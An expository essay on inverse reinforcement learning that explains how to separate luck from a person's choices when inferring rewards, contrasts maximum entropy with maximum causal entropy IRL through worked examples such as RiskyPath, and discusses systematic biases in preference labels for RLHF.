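# Blaming chance or blaming the person when inferring what people want from their behaviour

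## When someone gets a bad result, what could explain it?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods for inferring what a person values from their behaviour. A researcher records someone driving a car or steering a robot arm, then searches for a reward function that explains the recording. A reward function is a numerical statement of how much the person values each situation or action. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies the reward function and a computer searches for behaviour that scores well on it. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recounts two reasons Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave in 2000 for studying the inverse problem. It might help to model how people and animals learn, and it might supply the goal for a machine that must do well at a particular task.

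Inferring what people want from their behaviour is appealing partly because many tasks are easier to perform than to describe. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give walking and driving as examples, and add that car makers can gather demonstrations cheaply from their own customers. But people's results vary, and an observer who wants to learn from a bad result has to decide what caused it.

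Ruth, an office worker, has one hour for lunch. The canteen downstairs always has food, and a meal there is worth 1 to her. A meal at a noodle shop across town is worth 5, but the shop has a free table only one day in ten. On the other days she comes back without eating, which is worth 0. An observer who does not know these values sees her walk to the noodle shop and return hungry, and tries to infer how much she likes noodles.

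### Runs, rewards and policies

Researchers usually describe such a problem as a Markov decision process. Its states are the situations Ruth can be in, such as sitting at her desk or standing at the shop door, and its actions are what she can do in each. Transition probabilities are the chances of each next state, and they depend only on the present state and the action taken. A policy gives the probability that she takes each action in each state. A run is one pass through the process, and its return is the sum of the rewards along the way. Many papers also shrink later rewards by a discount factor, but that isn't needed for a single lunch hour.

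Gleave and Toyer write the probability of a run as a product. For a run of two steps it is

P(run) = P(s0) × π(a0 | s0) × T(s1 | s0, a0) × π(a1 | s1) × T(s2 | s1, a1)

where s stands for a state, a for an action, π for the policy and T for the transition probabilities. Ruth is responsible for the π factors and the world for the T factors.

Suppose the observer is comparing two guesses about Ruth's reward function and knows the true odds of getting a table. The T factors are the same under both guesses, so they cancel, and only her action probabilities can favour one guess over the other. Once he has seen her set out, he learns nothing more about her tastes from her coming back hungry. That outcome could matter only by putting her in a new situation where she has to choose again.

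### Boltzmann rationality

*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, calls IRL ill-posed because several reward functions can lead to the same best policy. In the extreme case, every reward is zero and anything Ruth does is equally good. Ng and Russell's original remedy was to require that, under the right reward function, the demonstrator (the person being observed) beat every alternative policy by a set margin. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* notes that real demonstrations are noisy and sometimes suboptimal. The margin leaves little room for that. An observer who assumed that Ruth chose perfectly would have to conclude that noodles are worth at least 10 to her, because otherwise a 10% chance of them would be worth less than a sure 1.

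The usual way to make room for error is Boltzmann rationality, the assumption that people choose better actions exponentially more often, with random slips. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes it as the most popular stochastic model in reward inference. In symbols,

P(a | s) ∝ exp(beta × Q(s, a))

Q(s, a) is the expected return of taking action a in state s and choosing well afterwards. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so dividing the expression on its right by the sum of that expression over all available actions gives a probability. The rationality parameter, beta, sets how rarely the person makes mistakes. When beta is zero, the person picks at random, and as it grows, their choices get closer to perfect.

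For Ruth, Q is 1 for the canteen and 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 for the noodle shop. She sets out for the noodle shop on 50% of days when beta is 0, 38% when beta is 1, 8% when beta is 5, and fewer than 1% when beta is 10. When beta is 1, the probability that she goes there and comes back hungry is 0.38 × 0.9, or about 0.34.

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, derive the Boltzmann model's exponential formula for a person who settles for choices that fall, on average, within some distance of the best. The Boltzmann model is the most random way of choosing that fits this description, and a larger allowed distance gives a smaller beta. Psychologists and economists have long used the same formula, which they call the Luce-Shepard choice rule.

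The exponential also makes a slip rarer the more the person would lose by it. If the canteen meal were worth 3 instead of 1, Ruth's trips at beta 1 would fall from 38% of days to 8%. Some researchers instead assume that lapses are equally likely whatever the stakes. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes a model in which the person follows the Boltzmann formula in 90% of cases and decides at random in the rest.

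Beta and the rewards enter the formula only as a product. Doubling every reward and halving beta leaves every probability unchanged, so choices alone cannot determine both. Beta is therefore not identifiable, meaning that even unlimited choice data would not recover it. According to the survey, estimating beta requires a separate reward function for calibration, and the common version of the model assumes a beta of 1. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) describes the standard practice as treating beta as one fixed number for the overall noisiness of people's feedback.

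The same model covers preference comparisons, in which a person judges which of two behaviours or answers is better. The options are now whole runs, and the usual version scores each by its return:

P(run 1 preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−beta × (return 1 − return 2)))

When beta is 1, a judge comparing noodles for lunch (return 5) with lunch in the canteen (return 1) prefers the noodles about 98% of the time.

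### Four explanations of one missed lunch

Ruth is back at her desk, hungry, because no table was free at the shop. Nine trips in ten end that way. Chance partly explains her hunger, but it doesn't explain why she went, because it affected the outcome only after she had chosen. If tables had been free nine days in ten, the trip would have been worth 4.5 on average, and bad luck would have been enough to explain the result.

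Her choice might have been a slip. She knows the odds, values noodles at 5, and turned the wrong way out of the building because she was distracted. In the model, such slips happen on about 8% of days when beta is 5.

Or she might be wrong about the odds. If she thinks the shop has a table two days in five, the trip looks worth 0.4 × 5 = 2 to her, so setting out is sensible. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, built a method on this possibility. An action that is poor in the real world can be close to the best under the person's believed dynamics, the transition probabilities they think are true. Their examples include hitting a tennis ball into the net and skidding on an icy road, and they cite evidence that people tend to ignore or underestimate inertia.

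The last possibility is that the person wanted something the observer did not expect. Ruth may value noodles at 20, so that even a 10% chance of getting them is worth 2, or she may have wanted the walk.

At beta 5, if Ruth believes the odds are 40%, she sets out 99% of the time. She does the same if she knows the true odds and values noodles at 20. One trip therefore favours either explanation over a slip by about 13 to 1, before the observer considers how plausible each was to begin with. If he had assumed a beta of 1, the ratio would be only about 2 to 1, so much of how he divides the blame depends on a number he chose for convenience.

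Ruth's trip fits the false belief and the strong taste equally well. Either would make the outing worth exactly 2 in her eyes, so watching any number of identical lunch hours would not break the tie. Theorems set limits on how far richer data can help. Yet the two explanations call for different help. A friend should tell Ruth how rarely tables come free if she is misinformed, but book her a table if she loves noodles.

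People reason this way without training. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, showed 40 people a map of someone taking a roundabout route past a closed noodle shop to a vegetarian cafe. The subjects knew nothing about the walker's tastes or knowledge, and wrote their own explanations. One wrote that the walker had been heading for the noodle shop, found it closed and settled for the cafe. Another possible explanation was that the walker went the long way round to avoid the temptation of a donut shop. In this episode and a companion one with 31 other subjects, people offered explanations based on false belief or preference more often than ones based on temptation. Temptation fits awkwardly among the four explanations because it is an error that always pulls in the same direction, whereas the Boltzmann model treats errors as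 random.

### Splitting a result into advantage and luck

Players of games of chance want to separate bad decisions from bad luck, and they can do so exactly. Zare (2000), a mathematician who writes about backgammon, gives the formula "Final − Initial = Net Luck + Net Skill". The version for a Markov decision process takes a few lines to derive.

Let V(s) be the expected return from state s for someone who makes the best choices from there on. The advantage of an action is its expected return minus that of the best available action:

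A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

It is zero for a best action and negative for any other. The luck term is the difference between what a step actually brought and what the chosen action brings on average. If the step gave reward r and led to state s′, then

L = r + V(s′) − Q(s, a)

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, use this same expression for the effect of random transitions on a result. Adding the two definitions makes Q drop out:

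A + L = r + V(s′) − V(s)

Now add up the steps of a run. Each state in the middle appears twice, once with a plus sign as the end of one step and once with a minus sign as the start of the next, so those terms cancel. What remains is

return + V(final state) − V(starting state) = sum of advantages + sum of luck terms

Luck terms average zero because Q(s, a) is defined as the average of r + V(s′) over all possible next states, weighted by the true transition probabilities. Subtracting an average from the quantities that went into it leaves an average of zero. This holds for each state and action separately, so people who choose badly are no unluckier, on average, than people who choose well.

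Zinkevich, Bowling and colleagues (2006), in *Optimal Unbiased Estimators for Evaluating Agent Performance*, proved more generally that the correction for chance still averages zero if any guess replaces V, provided each luck term subtracts the average under the true odds. A poor guess makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it. Pan and Schölkopf (2024), in *Skill or Luck?*, reach the same split by imagining a second player called nature, who picks the next state after each action. The luck term is nature's advantage. They measure the person's advantages against any chosen policy, whereas the definition here uses the best one, so theirs can be positive.

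For Ruth, the starting value is 1, since the canteen is her best option, and the final value is 0, since lunch is over.

| Lunch | Chance, given the choice | Return | Advantage | Luck | Return minus starting value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canteen | 100% | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Noodle shop, table free | 10% | 5 | −0.5 | +4.5 | +4 |
| Noodle shop, no table | 90% | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |

The gamble's advantage is −0.5 whether or not she gets a table. The effect of luck averages 0.1 × 4.5 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0. On a day she goes hungry, she ends up 1 below where she started, half from her choice and half from not getting a table. On a day she gets a table, her trip has a much higher return than the canteen, even though her decision was just as poor.

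The final value matters when a record stops early. Suppose it ends while Ruth is still walking. She has collected nothing, but she still has a 10% chance of noodles, which is worth 0.5. The left side of the identity is 0 + 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, which is just the advantage of her choice, because luck has not yet affected her result.

If the observer uses the wrong odds, the luck terms no longer average zero. An observer who thinks the shop has a table half the time will value the trip at 2.5 and find no fault with it. He will then record luck of +2.5 on one trip in ten and −2.5 on the other nine, an average of −2, so Ruth will seem to make sound decisions but have unusually bad luck.

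When the odds are certain, as in poker, separating luck from skill can change how we judge a result. Zinkevich and colleagues describe a hand in which Alice, holding a pair of jacks, loses nine small bets to Bob, who holds a six and a five and gets two more sixes in the next three cards. They judge that Alice outplayed him. Kim and Sandholm (2026), in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, recall that the poker program Pluribus finished an experiment against human players with a loss, but that its evaluators found its play superhuman after correcting the results of the same hands for luck.

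Kim and Sandholm also show how to abuse the method. They tuned the value function, the stand-in for V, on the same hands they used it to evaluate. One function tuned this way showed every player in the data winning more than 2 big blinds per hand. Players regard even 0.1 as immense, and they can't all win, because one player's gain is another's loss. Other functions gave overwhelming statistical evidence that each player had won, and also that each had lost. Kim and Sandholm advise choosing the value function before looking at the data.

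That advice is hard to follow in IRL. The rules of poker fix the payoffs, so you only have to guess the value of a half-finished hand. An observer of Ruth is trying to infer her payoffs, and each guess about them changes V, Q and the split between luck and choice. If noodles are worth 5 to her, half of the hungry day's shortfall comes from her own choice. If they are worth 20, the starting value is 2, the trip has an advantage of zero, and the whole shortfall of 2 is bad luck.

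### What each kind of data shows and hides

A list of results without the actions is the least informative kind of record. Each result mixes advantage and luck in unknown proportions, and only averaging over many runs from the same starting point removes the luck. A poker log also includes the actions, stakes and odds, so analysts can separate advantage from luck in each hand.

Demonstrations show states and actions. With many runs, or a good simulator, the observer can also work out the true transition probabilities. He does not see the rewards, so he cannot see advantages or luck terms either. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026), the demonstrator receives rewards and acts on a changing estimate of what each action is worth, while the observer gets only the sequence of states and actions. The observer also cannot see the dynamics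 the person believed in. Reddy and colleagues point out that a recording contains the next state that occurred, which may differ from the one the person expected. The options the person had in mind are hidden too. Jeon and colleagues treat a demonstration as a choice from every run the person could have produced, and warn that an observer who gets this set wrong may infer the wrong rewards. For example, if Ruth thought the canteen was shut that day, she was not choosing between a gamble and a sure 1 when she made her trip.

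Preference comparisons show both options and the judge's choice, but they too leave out the rewards, and they don't record what the judge was comparing. Shown a canteen lunch and a lucky noodle lunch, a judge who compares returns will pick the noodles, 5 against 1. A judge who compares the quality of the decisions, as in the regret model that Knox and colleagues propose, will lean towards the canteen, whose advantage is 0 against −0.5 for the noodles. A single pair of runs also leaves out the odds, because it shows only one outcome for each action. A picture of Ruth eating noodles doesn't show that she would have gone hungry on nine days out of ten.

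## What happens when a method treats chance as something the person chose?

An observer who has demonstrations and a good estimate of the odds still needs a rule for how probable each run would be under each guess about the rewards. In 2008, Brian Ziebart and colleagues proposed an influential rule, maximum entropy IRL, which scores each whole run by the exponential of its return. The rule is sound when every action has a certain result, but when chance plays a part, it treats luck as something the person controls. In 2010, Ziebart's group published a corrected method, maximum causal entropy IRL, in which the person controls their actions but not how chance affects the results.

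### When every action has a certain result

Maximum entropy IRL starts from features, which are countable properties of a run, such as the minutes Ruth spends walking or the meals she eats. The observer assumes that her return is a weighted sum of these features, and averages each feature over the demonstrations. Many probability distributions over runs would produce the same averages. The method picks the one with the highest entropy, which is the average of −log(probability) and measures how unpredictable the runs are. Gleave and Toyer give a reason from game theory: this choice minimises the observer's expected prediction loss if an adversary may pick the true distribution from all those that fit the data. The chosen distribution has the form

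P(run) = exp(return) / Z

where Z is the sum of exp(return) over all possible runs.

To find the weights, a computer starts with a guess and calculates the average features of the runs the formula predicts from it. It raises the weight on walking if the demonstrations contain more walking than predicted, and lowers it if they contain less. It repeats this until the averages match. These weights also make the recorded runs as probable as possible. Beta doesn't appear because the formula fixes it at 1.

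The formula describes a choice among whole runs, but a person chooses one action at a time. If results are certain, the two descriptions agree. Suppose the person picks each action with probability

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

where V(s) is the logarithm of the sum of exp(Q(s, a)) over the available actions. This is the Boltzmann formula with beta at 1. V is now a "soft" value, a smoothed maximum that always lies a little above the best Q. If action a always leads to state s′, then Q(s, a) = r + V(s′), and each step adds r + V(s′) − V(s) to the log probability of the run. When you add up the steps, the values in the middle cancel, just as they did when splitting a result into advantage and luck. What remains is

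P(run) = exp(return) / exp(V(s0))

which is the maximum entropy formula, with Z = exp(V(s0)). City driving comes close to meeting the condition, since a driver who turns left ends up in the street on the left, and Ziebart and colleagues applied their method to taxi routes in Pittsburgh.

Even here, the formula has a weakness in how it treats similar options, which is unrelated to chance. *Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Mai, Chan and Jaillet, 2019) describes three equally good routes, two of which are the same road except for a short fork. The formula gives each route a probability of one third. As the fork shrinks to nothing, a traveller would come to see only two roads, so the separate road should get a probability of one half and each branch of the fork one quarter.

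### Buying a lucky result

If results are uncertain, exp(return) / Z leaves out the odds. The obvious repair is to multiply them in:

P(run) = exp(return) × T(s1 | s0, a0) × T(s2 | s1, a1) × … / Z

where Z now adds up the same products over all runs. Gleave and Toyer show what goes wrong by moving the transition probabilities into the exponent:

P(run) = exp(return + log T(s1 | s0, a0) + log T(s2 | s1, a1) + …) / Z

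The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so each of these terms acts as a penalty. The penalty is log 2, or 0.69, when the modelled person chooses a one-in-two result, 2.30 for a one-in-ten result and 6.91 for a one-in-a-thousand result. A large enough return outweighs any such penalty. In reality, as Gleave and Toyer point out, if a step has a tiny chance of happening, no policy can make runs that contain it more likely than that chance.

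None of the papers discussed here applies the formula to a case like Ruth's. A lunch of noodles scores 5 − 2.30 = 2.70, and lunch at the canteen scores 1. The formula predicts that she sets out for the noodle shop on 85% of days, compared with 38% under the action-by-action model with the same beta. It also predicts that she eats noodles on 80% of days, although the shop has a table on only one day in ten.

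Z also distorts inference because it mixes the odds with the rewards. The transition probabilities no longer cancel when the observer compares two reward functions, so Ruth's bad luck counts as evidence about her tastes. Suppose the observer knows that the canteen is worth 1 to her and is deciding whether noodles are worth 5 or 0. He sees her go to the shop and come back hungry. In the action-by-action model, she sets out on 38% of days if noodles are worth 5 and on 27% if they are worth 0, so the trip is weak evidence, about 1.4 to 1, that she likes them. Under the repaired formula, a hungry return has a probability of 4.9% if noodles are worth 5 and 24% if they are worth 0, so the same trip is evidence, at about 5 to 1, that noodles are worthless to her.

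More data doesn't fix this. Suppose Ruth behaves as the action-by-action model says, and the observer records years of lunches. He sets the value of going hungry at 0 and fits the other two values. In his records, trips that end in noodles are one ninth as common as trips that end in hunger, because that ratio depends only on how often the shop has a table. In the formula, they are exp(value of noodles) / 9 times as common. The formula matches the records only if noodles are worth 0, so the observer will conclude that Ruth doesn't care whether she eats noodles or goes hungry. The formula implies that if she cared, she would have found a table more often.

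### Two kinds of randomness

The correction begins with the entropy that the method maximises. Gleave and Toyer split the entropy of runs into two parts:

entropy of runs = transition entropy + causal entropy

Transition entropy adds up how unpredictable each next state is, given the present state and action. Causal entropy adds up how unpredictable each action is, given the state. Only causal entropy measures randomness in the person's own choices. A method that maximises the sum of the two favours risky actions because their results are hard to predict. If a person chooses between a sure thing and a coin flip, with no rewards at stake, there are three possible outcomes. Total entropy is highest when each has a probability of one third, which means the person gambles two times in three. Causal entropy is highest when the person gambles half the time. When every action has a certain result,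 transition entropy is zero, so maximising total entropy is the same as maximising causal entropy.

*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) applies the corrected method to large populations of interacting agents. It explains that "causal" means each action may depend on past and present states but not on what happens later.

Maximising causal entropy, while still matching the average features, leads to these equations:

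Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + average of V(s′) over the possible next states

V(s) = log of the sum of exp(Q(s, a)) over the available actions

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

The average uses the true transition probabilities. A computer solves the equations backwards from the last step, where Q is the reward. That Q gives V for the last step, which gives Q for the step before, and so on to the start. The only difference from the case where each action has only one possible result is that an average of V replaces a single V(s′).

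The repaired maximum entropy formula obeys nearly the same equations, except that the first line becomes

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + log of the average of exp(V(s′))

This Q is never lower than the causal one, because high values dominate an average of exponentials. The gap between the two is a premium for risk. When the stakes are small, the premium is about half the variance of the luck term. A coin flip for plus or minus 0.1 adds only 0.005, so the error does little harm in a nearly predictable world. But Ruth's trip, which is worth 0.5 on average, scores 2.76, a premium of 2.26.

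The difference between the methods also has a simple expression in terms of luck. If V is the soft value, the identity that splits a result into advantage and luck becomes

log probability of the person's actions = return − V(s0) − sum of luck terms

The causal method therefore subtracts luck from the return before evaluating the person's choices, whereas maximum entropy IRL leaves the luck in and applies a penalty for it.

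The soft value also affects how a method treats later mistakes. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* notes that Bayesian IRL, a method from 2007, allows for a mistake in the current choice but computes Q as if the person will choose perfectly from the next step on. It therefore gives more probability to routes with fewer forks, even when the returns are equal. The soft recursion removes this bias because the value of each state reflects all the choices that follow.

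Once luck is accounted for, the remaining variation is in the person's own actions. Gleave and Toyer describe it as random mistakes. The survey shows that economists get the same probabilities by assuming that the person chooses perfectly, but for reasons the observer can't fully see. Ruth may set out for the noodle shop because of a craving that isn't recorded in any data. The formula separates the person's part from the world's, but it is the same under both assumptions, so it can't be used to distinguish a mistake from a hidden reason.

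### RiskyPath, worked through

Gleave and Toyer illustrate the fault with RiskyPath, a task they simplified from Ziebart's doctoral thesis. A person wants to reach a goal. The safe route goes through a halfway point and takes two steps. A shortcut takes one step, but half the time the person falls and cannot get back.

Suppose the task lasts five steps, each step that ends at the goal brings a reward g, and each step that ends at the bottom of the fall brings p. The safe route returns 4g, and the shortcut returns either 5g or 5p with equal chance. To keep the arithmetic simple, the person makes only one decision, at the start. The figures below are a new calculation from the formulas above, with g = 1 and p = −100.

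| Model | Score of safe route | Score of shortcut | Probability of shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential of return, odds left out | 4 | 5 | 73% |
| Exponential of return, odds multiplied in | 4 | 5 − 0.69 = 4.31 | 58% |
| Maximum causal entropy | 4 | (5 − 500) / 2 = −247.5 | about 1 in 10^109 |

Multiplying in the odds lowers the shortcut's score by 0.69, but the extra step at the goal raises it by 1, so the modelled person takes the shortcut 58% of the time. The fall's severity has almost no effect because exp(−500) is practically zero, and the answer would still be 58% if the fall were ten thousand times worse. A robot that took the shortcut 58% of the time would fall on half of those attempts and average about −141 per run, whereas the safe route always earns 4.

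The formula's prediction gets worse if we assume the person is more competent. With beta at 5 instead of 1, the formula gives the shortcut a probability of 99%, which approaches 100% as beta grows. In the causal model, a higher beta makes the shortcut even rarer.

Most of this error comes from allowing the model to use any distribution over runs, including ones that no policy could produce. Transition entropy alone can't explain an error this large. A person who maximised expected return plus the full entropy of runs would get a bonus of 0.69 for the coin flip and would still avoid the shortcut, because it lowers expected return by 251.5.

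Now turn the problem around. The observer doesn't know g or p, and sees someone take the safe route every time. With the odds multiplied in, the probability of the safe route is

1 / (1 + ½ exp(g) + ½ exp(5p − 4g))

However bad the fall is, the method can't give the safe choice a probability above 1 / (1 + ½ exp(g)), where g is the reward for each step spent at the goal. This limit is 42% if g is 1, 67% if g is 0, 84% if g is −1 and 99.7% if g is −5. The fit therefore keeps improving as g becomes more negative, as long as the fall is worse still. The method infers that the person dislikes the goal and takes the long way round to spend four steps there instead of five. After ten safe choices in a row, it favours g = −5 over the true value of 1 by about 5,000 to 1.

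In the causal model, the probability of the safe route is

1 / (1 + exp(2.5p − 1.5g))

This is close to 1 if the person values the goal (g = 4 and p = 0 give 99.8%) or fears the fall (g = 0 and p = −4 give more than 99.9%). The true values fit almost perfectly, but so do many others, including a mild dislike of the goal combined with a much stronger dislike of the fall. Watching someone who never gambles doesn't show which of these explains the caution, but under the causal model the true values at least remain among the candidates.

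Allowing only one decision exaggerates the first result. In the full task, the person can also wait at the halfway point, where the reward is zero, so walking on to the goal shows that they like it at least somewhat. That evidence would stop g from falling without limit, but the formula would still overrate the shortcut.

### Testing the prediction

Freire, Gleave and colleagues (2020), in *DERAIL*, put RiskyPath into a set of small diagnostic tasks, each designed to expose one kind of failure. They gave most of the methods demonstrations from an optimal demonstrator, with the same rewards of 1 at the goal and −100 after a fall. They trained each method with 15 random seeds for 500,000 time steps, then calculated the exact expected return of the policy it had learned. On their scale, random behaviour scores 0 and the demonstrator scores 1. (An appendix to the paper lists the shortcut's outcomes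 without the fall, but the main text and diagram include it.)

Maximum entropy IRL did poorly and maximum causal entropy IRL did well, as Freire and colleagues had predicted. The other methods in the test avoided the problem, including adversarial IRL and behavioural cloning, which copies the demonstrator's actions directly. They explain that these methods use state-action pairs one at a time, instead of whole runs. The demonstrator never takes the shortcut from the starting state, so a method that compares how often the demonstrator and the learner take each action there will steer the learner away from the shortcut, without using any information about where it leads.

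The test measured behaviour, so a method could pass without inferring the right rewards. Behavioural cloning infers no rewards. A perfect demonstrator also makes copying unusually safe, because there are no mistakes to copy. The result confirms that the fault appears in working software as well as in theory, but it doesn't show that every method with a good score correctly divides the blame between chance and the person.

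### Later methods that assume certain results

The causal method needs the transition probabilities to average V over the next states, and in its classic form it also needs a list of states short enough to work through one by one. Researchers who wanted to learn from robots with many joints had neither. Gleave and Toyer describe two well-known methods that don't need a model of the world, but both rely on the results of actions being certain.

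Guided cost learning, from 2016, follows the original maximum entropy formula, which is hard to compute because it includes Z, a sum over every possible run. The method estimates the quantities it needs by sampling runs from a helper policy and weighting each one by exp(return) divided by its probability under the helper. It then trains the helper to produce runs that carry more weight. Gleave and Toyer say this is well founded only when results are certain. When chance affects results, a run that went well by luck counts as much as one that went well because of the person's choices. Methods that copy high-return runs can have the same fault.

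Adversarial IRL, from 2018, trains two networks against each other. One produces behaviour. The other, called the discriminator, tries to tell that behaviour from the demonstrator's. The discriminator gives each step a score of the form

f(s, a, s′) = g(s, a) + h(s′) − h(s)

leaving out the discount factor. Here g stands for the reward function that the method is trying to learn, and h is meant to absorb the value of being in each state. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* sets out the conditions for this to work. If results are certain, and rewards depend only on the state, then g matches the true reward function apart from a constant, and h matches V apart from a constant. If either condition fails, the split is only approximate.

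The luck identity shows that, with the true rewards and values, f would be r + V(s′) − V(s), which is the advantage plus the luck term. But to match the demonstrator, f has to equal the log probability of the action, which is the soft advantage alone. The two agree when results are certain, because the luck term is then zero. When results depend on chance, the true rewards and values would give the same action a higher score after good luck than after bad luck, although the demonstrator was equally likely to choose it in both cases. Training therefore pushes g and h away from the truth. Adversarial IRL still passed the RiskyPath test, which was possible because the test scored its behaviour and not its g.

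### Methods for a world with chance

Newer methods try to keep the causal model without requiring a full table of odds. *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (2025) uses the causal definitions, in which Q averages V over the next states, and works from recorded data alone. Both this paper and *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) call their framework "maximum entropy" IRL, although the second paper's formulas use the entropy of the person's actions. Readers therefore have to check which entropy a method maximises to tell whether it treats luck as chosen.

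*Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* makes the reward itself random, so the same action in the same state can bring a high reward one day and a low one the next.

*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes two estimators from 2025 that learn the averages they need from the next states in the data. One, by Adusumilli and Eckardt, combines an older method from economics with temporal-difference learning, which updates the estimated value of each state using the state that followed it. This estimator is less precise than the classic methods if the analyst knows the mathematical form of the transition probabilities. As the model of the transitions becomes richer, the classic methods get worse and the new estimator eventually outperforms them.

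GLADIUS, by Kang and colleagues, corrects for chance that would otherwise be counted as error. A common way to train a value estimate is to minimize the squared gap between Q and the result of the next step. Suppose the estimate for Ruth's trip is exactly right, at 0.5. On one day in ten the gap is 4.5, and on the other nine it is −0.5, so the average squared gap is 2.25 even though the estimate has no error. GLADIUS trains a second network to predict the average value of the next state, uses it to estimate how much of the squared gap comes from chance, and subtracts that part. According to the survey, it is the first method of its type guaranteed to reach the best solution, as long as its networks can represent the true values. It also requires the analyst to know the reward for one action in every state.

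A known reward can help adversarial IRL too. Lee and colleagues (2026) studied readers of serialised fiction, and had to separate their enjoyment of the current episode from their hope of good ones later. They assumed that a reader who quits gets a payoff of zero from then on. According to the survey, this assumption fixes h and lets g depend on the action as well as the state. The method then works on the text of the chapters, without a separate model of what readers expect to come next. But it depends on the assumption about quitting, which the data can't confirm.

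### The old formula in current use

In *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021) defend the formula that multiplies in the odds. They call its original derivation heuristic and supply a rigorous one, which shows that the formula gives the distribution over runs closest to the true dynamics among all those that match the demonstrated features. They measure closeness by Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average log ratio between the probabilities that two distributions assign. They also found that the published algorithms only approximated the quantities the formula needs, and that calculating them exactly produced better learned rewards.

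Their proof shows where the penalty comes from. Changing a fair coin into one that always lands on the favourable side gives a divergence of exactly log 2. The formula changes the odds of chance events as little as it can, but it does change them. That would suit a person who could alter those odds, subject to a penalty. Snoswell and colleagues say the distribution can be read as a policy that changes over time. But when outcomes are uncertain, a policy can't produce this distribution, because it sets only the probabilities of actions, not of their outcomes.

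The formula is harmless when a programmer uses it as a target distribution and searches for the policy whose distribution of runs is closest to it under the true odds. The transition probabilities then appear in both distributions and cancel, leaving expected return plus causal entropy as the objective. *Multi-Mode Process Control Using Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the formula in an argument that ends with this objective.

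A method can go wrong when it treats the formula as the probability of what a demonstrator did. *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference* (2025) assumes that demonstrators maximise expected return plus the entropy of their actions, which is the causal model. It then gives the probability of a run as exp(return) times the odds, divided by Z. The causal model and the formula agree if results are certain, but in RiskyPath the causal model gives the shortcut a probability of about 1 in 10^109, while the formula gives it 58%.

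*Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) goes further and says that the 2008 method "handles expert suboptimality and environmental stochasticity" because it models a full distribution over runs. The method does handle suboptimal demonstrators, but the RiskyPath calculation and the DERAIL test both suggest that it does not handle chance.

*Principles of Robot Autonomy*, the textbook from October 2026, starts more carefully, by limiting exp(return) / Z to environments where the present state and action fully determine the next state. For other environments, it multiplies in the transition probabilities, and the method is then to choose the reward weights that make the demonstrations most probable under the result. The section on the method contains no warning about risk and doesn't mention causal entropy. A student who followed these instructions with a robot on a slippery floor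 could conclude that a careful demonstrator dislikes their destination.

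## What happens when a consistent human error is treated as random noise?

Even after accounting for luck, an IRL method still has to explain why people sometimes choose badly. Boltzmann rationality treats every bad choice as a random slip. This works for a driver who occasionally misses a turning, but if a driver always brakes too late, each new recording makes the observer more confident that the driver enjoys stopping close to the car in front.

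### What beta can absorb

In the Boltzmann model, a worse option is never more likely than a better one, however low beta is. Beta can therefore account for errors that scatter around the best choice, but not for an error that makes someone choose the worse option more often than the better one.

Suppose Ruth overestimates her chance of a table and sets out for noodles on 99% of days, although the canteen is the better choice. If the observer already knows how much she values each lunch, no value of beta explains her behaviour. The closest fit is zero, which would mean she chooses at random with even odds, yet she does the same thing almost every day. If he doesn't know how much she values noodles, he will estimate it at 20, and seeing a thousand more lunches will only make him more confident in that estimate. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026)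 also makes the point that when demonstrators are slightly mistaken about their task, no number of demonstrations removes the resulting bias.

Preference comparisons have the same weakness. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter and colleagues used questions that tempt people into well-known reasoning errors. In one example, people read about a politically active woman called Linda and judge that she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible. The team paired each correct answer with a tempting wrong one and labelled the wrong one as preferred three times out of four. After training on these labels with a fixed beta, a language model's accuracy fell from 42.4% to about 1.7%, whether beta was 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 or 1.

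The formula shows why changing beta didn't help. If three in four labels favour the wrong answer, the best-fitting reward is log(3)/beta higher for that answer. A different beta changes the size of that gap but not which answer gets the higher reward.

Horter and colleagues instead gave each comparison its own beta. A second language model estimated how likely the chosen answer was to reflect a bias, and beta fell towards zero as that estimate rose. The trained model then answered correctly 67.6% of the time. If a single question has three wrong labels and one right one, training favours the correct answer once the right label's beta is more than three times that of each wrong label.

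Used this way, beta reflects how reliable the second model, the judge, rates each label, rather than how noisy the labels are. The method therefore works only as well as the judge does. Compared with a fixed beta, it raised the share of correct answers by over 80 percentage points on the 21 types of bias that the judge detected with more than 85% accuracy, but by one point at most on four types where the judge was close to guessing. The team also used 20 checked examples of each bias to reverse the judge's scores where they were consistently backwards. The labels were artificial, so the experiment doesn't show how often real annotators make these errors.

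### When beta is too high or too low

If rewards can take any size, a wrong beta only rescales them. The best action stays the same, so a robot that always picks it loses nothing. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* uses a stricter measure that also gives a policy credit for randomness, and on that measure the loss grows with the square of the mismatch in beta.

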